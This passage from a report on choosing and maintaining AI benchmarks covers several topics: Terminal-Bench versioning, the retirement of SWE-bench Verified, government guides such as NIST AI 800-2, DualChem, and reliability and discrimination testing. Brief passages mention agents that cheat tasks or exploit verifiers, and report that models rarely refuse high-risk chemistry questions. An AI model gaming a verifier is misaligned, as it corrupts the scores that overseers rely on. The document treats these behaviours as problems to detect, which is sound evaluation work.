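Frequent new versions can confuse users. In July, *Frontier-Bench* (Bharadwaj, Romero Calvo and colleagues, 2026) presented the harder set under that new name. The benchmark's community then voted to call it Terminal-Bench 3.0 (Revelo, *Frontier-Bench is now Terminal Bench 3.0*), so both names refer to the same benchmark.

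Removing easy tasks also lowers scores without any change in the models. Terminal-Bench removed saturated tasks in version 4.0, which has 66 tasks according to Snorkel AI. If an agent had solved 25 of the 74 tasks in version 3.0 (34%), including eight that the developers then removed, its score would now be 17 of 66 (26%). A reader who missed the version change might think the agent had become worse.

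Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* proposes a system of version numbers that limits this confusion and the cost of updates. The sales task illustrates the three levels:

| Change | Example in the sales task | What happens to old results |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | Someone corrects a spelling mistake that does not affect scores | The developers reuse them |
| Minor | The verifier starts to accept "$1,284.50" | The developers grade the saved files again |
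| Major | The agent gets different software in its container | The developers run the agents again |

The benchmark's version number changes by as much as that of its most heavily revised task. Regrading is possible only if the verifier runs in a separate container and someone has kept the agents' files. A registry that expects to correct its benchmarks should store these files from the start, because regrading costs far less than new runs with leading models.

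Terminal-Bench also recommends running a do-nothing agent and a cheating agent on every new or changed task. Running the cheating agent could have exposed the flaw in the FeatureBench task that had the reference solution in its container.

### Withdrawing SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 account of the benchmark. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

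A maintainer could fix the faulty tests, but models that have memorized published solutions would still score too high. Rescaling the scores would not help either, because faulty tests lower them while memorized solutions raise them, and the net effect differs from model to model. Only new tasks would solve both problems, and at that point it is clearer to recommend a different benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified remained in use after the withdrawal. Epoch AI still includes it in the Capabilities Index, where it is one of 59 benchmarks, so its flaws can have only a limited effect on the index. Harbor-Index includes five of its tasks. Leading models usually failed these tasks, so they probably had not memorised the solutions, but later models might. A registry can similarly stop recommending a benchmark but keep it listed, so that researchers can still find and reproduce old scores.

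### Signs that should trigger each response

The right response depends on whether someone can repair the benchmark and whether the repaired tasks would still separate the leading models. These cases suggest some practical signs:

| Response | Signs |
|---|---|
| Correct the tasks, and rescale old scores if the error rate is known | Reference solutions fail, or strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key; most tasks are sound and still hard |
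| Replace with a new version | Most tasks are saturated, or repairs change the agents' working conditions; the developers can supply new tasks |
| Withdraw the recommendation | Models reproduce published solutions; scores mix several faults that nobody can separate; nobody is able to repair or replace the tasks |

Checking where models agree with each other but not with the answer key is a useful and easy way to find possible errors in the key. On several questions from AA-LCR, a test of reasoning over long documents, all 16 systems that Shi and colleagues tested gave the same answer, which differed from the key. People checked and found that the systems were right. A maintainer could search for such questions automatically, but a person has to confirm each one because models can make the same mistake.

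The maintainer should also check a benchmark well before its top score nears 100%, because faulty tasks can lower the real maximum, as they do on CyberGym. Close to that maximum, any further gain could come from guessing the answer key's mistakes or exploiting the verifier. The maintainer should at least roughly estimate the error rate before announcing that models still have room to improve.

Retiring a benchmark is easier if the registry has recorded why it chose it. Vals AI included Terminal-Bench because companies increasingly reported it, it resembled real engineering work, and no model at first scored above 50% on its hard tasks. Version 2.1 still resembles real work but is no longer as difficult, and Vals AI has archived it. A maintainer could publish each recommendation with the reasons for it, the date it was last checked and the score at which the next review is due. Users would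 then know when a recommendation had expired, even if the maintainers were slow to withdraw it.

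## What government evaluators contribute to the choice

Governments influence the choice of benchmarks by paying for tools and upkeep, advising evaluators on how to select benchmarks, commissioning new ones and running their own tests. No government appears to publish a list of benchmarks it endorses, so a maintainer who needs a reference set probably can't copy one from a government.

South Korea has come fairly close to making an official choice of benchmarks through its state-backed competition to develop national AI models. In the second round, benchmark results counted for 40 of the 100 points, experts' judgements for 35 and users' judgements for 25, according to the journalist 서 (2026) in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. The government had to pick benchmarks for the competition, but this is not the same as recommending them for general use.

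### Who steers Inspect Evals

UK AISI has the most direct influence on registries because it built Inspect, the framework that Inspect Evals depends on. It set up Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre, and has helped pay for its upkeep. Allaire reported that, at launch, the collection included most of the benchmarks that leading AI companies commonly used in their announcements. Public money therefore first made those benchmarks easier to run, along with tests of cybersecurity and safeguards.

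Many evaluators now depend on Inspect. In 2026 UK AISI released its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the infrastructure behind large evaluations. In the announcement, it counted more than 240 contributors to Inspect and more than 200 ready-made evaluations in Inspect Evals. Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, partly because building similar sandboxes would have taken months. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and other governments' institutions use it too. UK AISI chose these examples to promote its tools, but they still show that several prominent evaluators share the same software.

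UK AISI has more control over the form of benchmarks than over their subjects. The Register accepts only benchmarks that use Inspect, so authors who work in another framework have to convert theirs first. When the institute adds a feature to Inspect, such as a new kind of sandbox, some benchmarks become easier to build. Tests that don't fit the framework at all, such as having an AI agent run a café, are excluded. The institute can also pay for work on areas it cares about and send the maintainers feedback, as it did in 2025.

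Outside maintainers have made the decisions about individual benchmarks. Arcadia Impact described its job as helping contributors add benchmarks, bringing the code up to standard and adjusting it in response to users. Its published selection priorities did not give UK AISI a vote or veto. Since the switch to open listing, contributors have chosen which benchmarks to submit and the maintainers have set the technical requirements. UK AISI influences the maintainers mainly through funding. The project has had so few staff that losing this funding would slow repairs to every benchmark.

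### The International Network's selection steps

Governments also publish advice on choosing benchmarks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed its first guide, *Best Practice*, in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests instead of building new ones.

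The Network advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they look at any benchmarks. They should then define the ability they want to measure, survey the public benchmarks and check each candidate. Suppose an evaluator in 2026 wants to know which leading model is best at science, and considers GPQA Diamond:

| Step | What the evaluator has to settle | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the results are for | Comparing the leading models |
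| Ability | Exactly what to measure, and what to leave out | Answering graduate-level science questions, but not designing experiments |
| Claim | Whether the questions match the benchmark's description | The evaluator reads a sample of the 198 questions |
| Relevance | Whether the test measures the ability directly, is related to it or predicts a real outcome | A direct measure of answering questions, but only related to doing research |
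| Difficulty | Whether scores will separate the models | Too easy, since the top five are three questions apart |
| Quality | Whether the questions are varied, numerous and new to the models | Three sciences, but few questions, all of them public |
| Practicality | Cost, compatibility and earlier results | Cheap, with many published scores |

The benchmark's difficulty makes it unsuitable for this purpose, but it could still suit an evaluator who wanted to compare a small model for phones with the leading models of 2024. A registry should therefore state the purpose for which it recommends a benchmark. For example, "recommended for comparing small models" would be more useful than "recommended" alone.

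The number of questions can also rule out a benchmark. The Network suggests a power analysis, which estimates how many questions an evaluator needs to detect a real difference. Suppose two models would score p₁ = 95% and p₂ = 92% on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant gap between their average scores, the evaluator needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

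or about 1,050 questions. A paired comparison needs fewer, but even in the best case, where the weaker model never solves a question that the stronger one misses, it takes about 250. GPQA Diamond is too small either way.

The Network's advice on prompt tuning also puts small benchmarks at a disadvantage. Evaluators often adjust the prompt to get a model's best performance, and the Network warns them not to do this on the questions they use for the final score. As a rule of thumb, it suggests tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the final run, though evaluators with a large benchmark can tune on a smaller share. On GPQA Diamond, keeping 20–30% would leave only 40 to 59 questions, too few for a precise score. A registry could help by publishing a standard split for each benchmark, so that evaluators who tune their prompts still report scores on the same questions.

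These steps differ from the priorities Inspect Evals used. The Network considers how people built and validated a benchmark and whether others have used it, but not whether its authors are well known. This is fairer to newcomers but takes longer. The Network says it is still an open question which steps an evaluator with little money should put first.

For the survey of public benchmarks, the Network mentions software that comes with many already installed, naming Inspect and Moonshot, a toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. It doesn't recommend any particular benchmark in either. The mention may still influence which benchmarks evaluators use, because an evaluator with limited time will probably start with whatever is installed.

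The guide leaves out several kinds of test, including agentic tests, tests of safeguards and studies of how much a model helps people. For agentic tests, the Network refers readers to other sources, including the checklist from Zhu and colleagues, and notes that many of the guide's practices still apply. These gaps make the guide less useful to registries, which need the most help with agentic and safety benchmarks.

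### AI 800-2 and the EU's Code of Practice

The American guide, AI 800-2, fills some of these gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST, released a draft of the voluntary guide on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers agents as well as language models. It also advises evaluators on analysing results, which the Network leaves out.

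There was no sign of a final version by early December. NIST's list of the centre's updates did not include one, though the list is not conclusive because it omits the notice of the draft. The Network was still linking to the draft in July.

The two guides agree on a lot, but this is weak evidence that their shared advice is right, because the Network built openly on the draft of AI 800-2. NIST reports that the Network's preliminary consensus of December 2025 reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. The Network's repeated references to the draft support this claim, though an agency may exaggerate its influence.

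NIST does not seem to be moving towards an official list either. In August it released another draft, AI 200-2, with a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) presents this as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests".

The EU sets stricter conditions in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the Code's safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The sales task could fail on any of these:

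- It would lack internal validity if the verifier rejected correct totals because of a dollar sign, since the score would then reflect a fault in the test.
- It would lack external validity if companies' real sales files were much messier than orders.csv, since the score would not carry over to real work.
- It would lack reproducibility if the file came from a website whose owner kept changing the figures.

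These conditions apply to the evidence, so a company can meet them with many different benchmarks. A registry can help most with reproducibility, by pinning the code and data, and it can support internal validity by publishing audits. It cannot certify external validity for every use, because that depends on what the company wants to conclude. For example, a test of tidy spreadsheets may be good evidence about one customer's work but not another's.

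### Tests that governments commission or run

A government that finds no suitable benchmark can order a new one or do its own testing. The United States did both in 2026:

| Test | What it measures | Who chooses the tasks | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualChem | Correct answers to sensitive chemistry questions, and willingness to answer them | Scale AI, in a field that the government chose | Summary results, but not the held-out questions |
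| AI Technology Evaluation | Image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety | NIST and the organisations that supply data | Task specifications, scores and error margins, but not the test data |
| Voluntary framework | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | The US government | In August 2026, neither the tasks nor the metrics |

Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, published the DualChem benchmark on 28 October. It developed the benchmark with CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Their agreement dates from February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), experts assembled 600 questions on topics such as designing molecules and making chemicals, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. The questions are deliberately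 ambiguous about whether the person asking is a chemist with a legitimate purpose or a criminal.

Scale tested about 30 leading models. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best reached about 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. This is not necessarily a mistake, because refusing would also turn away honest chemists. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

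Scale also wants DualChem to help measure uplift, meaning how much a model helps people beyond what they already know. The scores are only indirect evidence of this. A model may answer a question correctly without enabling a beginner to do anything in a laboratory, and the beginner might have found the same answer with a search engine. Measuring uplift directly means comparing people who have the model with people who don't. CAISSI has since drafted guidance on such evaluations, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.)

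NIST's AI Technology Evaluation covers less sensitive subjects. NIST (2026) announced it on 27 July with three tasks, all of which involve analysing images or video. Organisations can supply a private dataset and a task, or submit a model for testing. NIST runs every model on the same hidden data with the same metrics, and plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. This makes NIST close to the trusted host that a registry would need for private test sets, although the published plan does not provide for independent reviewers to inspect the data.

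The programme is still very small. NIST's road map (2026) describes a launch with three tests and results from one model, and a plan to expand eventually to hundreds of tasks, datasets or subject areas. For now, NIST warns users in its *FAQs* not to expect similar results on new tasks, and states that the results do not endorse any product. A maintainer could cite the scores as evidence of performance on those three tests, but should not treat them as a general ranking of models.

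The US voluntary framework is the hardest of the three to assess. It arose from an executive order of 2 June and is meant to help the government judge models' hacking ability before their release. The government invites AI companies to take part but does not compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework. Registries therefore could not yet use the framework to decide which cybersecurity benchmarks to recommend.

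### Does government support narrow what people measure?

One objection is that a dominant funder or toolkit can narrow the range of tests people use without forbidding any. If Inspect makes some tests easy to run and others awkward, busy evaluators will mostly run the easy ones. Abbas and colleagues similarly warned of "evaluation monocultures". The Network concedes part of the point in its own guide, noting that evaluators who automate scoring may drift towards abilities that a computer can grade easily and away from the ones they want to measure. It therefore recommends comparing automatic scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

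UK AISI can point out that Inspect is open source and that anyone can use it to write a benchmark on almost any subject. Without shared tools, small teams would spend months on sandboxes and logging and might have no time left to design unusual tests. Inspect therefore helps widen the range of subjects, but it does less for the range of methods, since an interview study or a field trial gains little from it. A registry can reduce this problem by listing benchmarks from several frameworks, as UK AISI's own catalogue does with Harbor's ports, and by linking to important studies that can't be run as code.

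Government priorities probably narrow the choice of benchmarks more than government software does. The US government chose chemistry for DualChem and hacking for the voluntary framework. In a March update on its policy tasks, NIST (2026) listed national security evaluations and tests of whether Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. These are legitimate subjects for a government to study, and companies may have little reason to pay for some of them. But a registry that copied its reference set from government work would cover national security well and much else poorly. The AI Technology Evaluation may broaden the range, since its first tasks include genomics and quantum science.

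The prospect of government contracts strengthens this effect. CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI service, and companies that want government business would have a reason to do well on whatever tests it uses. In South Korea, Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University proposed using foreign indices only as a pass mark, or giving them a weight of just 20–30%. Otherwise, Lee argued in Seo's report, the national budget would be spent optimising models for foreign leaderboards. Another academic warned that repeated use of old benchmarks encourages companies to train for the test. Rotating the benchmarks would help with this second problem, but changing them every round makes progress harder to measure.

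### Secret tasks and secret metrics

The best score on DualChem is about 67%, but nobody outside the project can tell whether the models missed the other questions because they lacked the knowledge or because the answer key has errors. Expert review makes such errors less likely but does not rule them out. Scale also has a commercial interest, since it hopes to build similar tests for the government in other fields.

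Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the secrecy is meant to protect against contamination. That is a good reason to hide the questions themselves.

The need to protect the answers is a much weaker reason to hide the rest of a test than to hide its questions. The owner can describe the scoring rules, the number of questions and the results of an outside review without giving away an answer. Publishing the metrics might help companies aim at them, but it also lets people judge whether the test measures something important. The AI Technology Evaluation comes closest to a good compromise, because NIST describes the tasks and publishes the scores while keeping the data hidden. DualChem reports useful results, but an independent audit of some of its questions would make those results more credible. The voluntary framework offered no such evidence in August. A registry could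 list DualChem and the AI Technology Evaluation on the same terms as other private tests, but it would have little to put in a listing for the framework.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Even a sound, open benchmark can hide important differences if it reports only average accuracy. Researchers at Princeton made this argument in their comments on AI 800-2. They had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) divides reliability into four parts:

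- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and technical faults.
- Predictability is whether it can tell when it is likely to fail.
- Safety is how much harm its failures cause.

Suppose two agents each score 70% on a benchmark. The first always solves the same 70% of the tasks, while the second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. The first agent would solve 70% of the tasks in all five of five runs, but the second would solve only about 17% (0.7⁵) in all five. A company could use the first agent safely by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but it couldn't predict which of the second agent's attempts would fail.

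The researchers found that reliability improved only slightly between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. They were also recommending their own method to NIST. The basic point follows from the arithmetic of repeated runs, so it does not depend on their data.

NIST's draft already mentioned robustness, repeated trials and worst-case behaviour, but Princeton University researchers objected that it treated the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They wanted benchmark selection to consider whether a test supports repeated runs, reworded prompts, questions about the agent's confidence and explicit limits on what the agent may do. The best argument against requiring all of this is cost. At Harbor's rough average of a dollar per trial, five runs of a 100-task benchmark cost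 $500 per model, and each set of reworded prompts adds to that. This is affordable for a small reference set, but not for every benchmark a registry lists.

Repeated runs also make it more important for tasks to be free of errors. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, almost all of the agents' predictability scores improved. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Registries should therefore correct a benchmark's answer key before using the benchmark to measure reliability.

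Averages can also hide discrimination. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) had tested whether language models steer homebuyers towards different areas according to race. In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), NFHA and 17 other civil rights and civil society groups argued that the most important decisions come at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. Even a carefully run test may miss discrimination if evaluators don't set out to look for it.

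The groups asked NIST to add two kinds of tests for systems in areas such as housing, lending and employment. A test for disparate treatment changes only a person's race, sex or other protected characteristic and checks whether the system's answer changes. A test for disparate impact checks whether one group has worse outcomes, even when the system applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also wanted evaluators to record whether each chosen benchmark can detect such differences, and asked NIST to support new benchmarks for these areas.

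For example, the record would help if a model gave good housing advice to 95% of a majority group but 70% of a minority group that makes up a fifth of users. Its average would be 90%, and even with a perfectly accurate benchmark, a reader would see no sign of a problem unless someone reported the groups separately.

NIST could reply that AI 800-2 is a general method, so evaluators can make discrimination their objective, and that CAISI planned further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. A voluntary guide also cannot impose the mandatory tests that the groups want. These replies explain why the draft is general, but the gap in discrimination testing remains. In the dataset from Baack and colleagues, companies' 2025 release announcements highlighted no bias benchmarks. NIST's policy tasks listed in March also include removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk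 Management Framework, so stronger federal guidance on discrimination seems unlikely soon. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), which also signed the letter, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most.

A registry can act on this objection without waiting for NIST. It can commission or seek out benchmarks for housing and lending, as Inspect Evals did for other areas with few benchmarks, and record on each listing whether the data allows evaluators to compare results between groups. NFHA's experience suggests keeping people involved in the checking, because its staff found invented answers and faulty prompts that automated scoring had missed.
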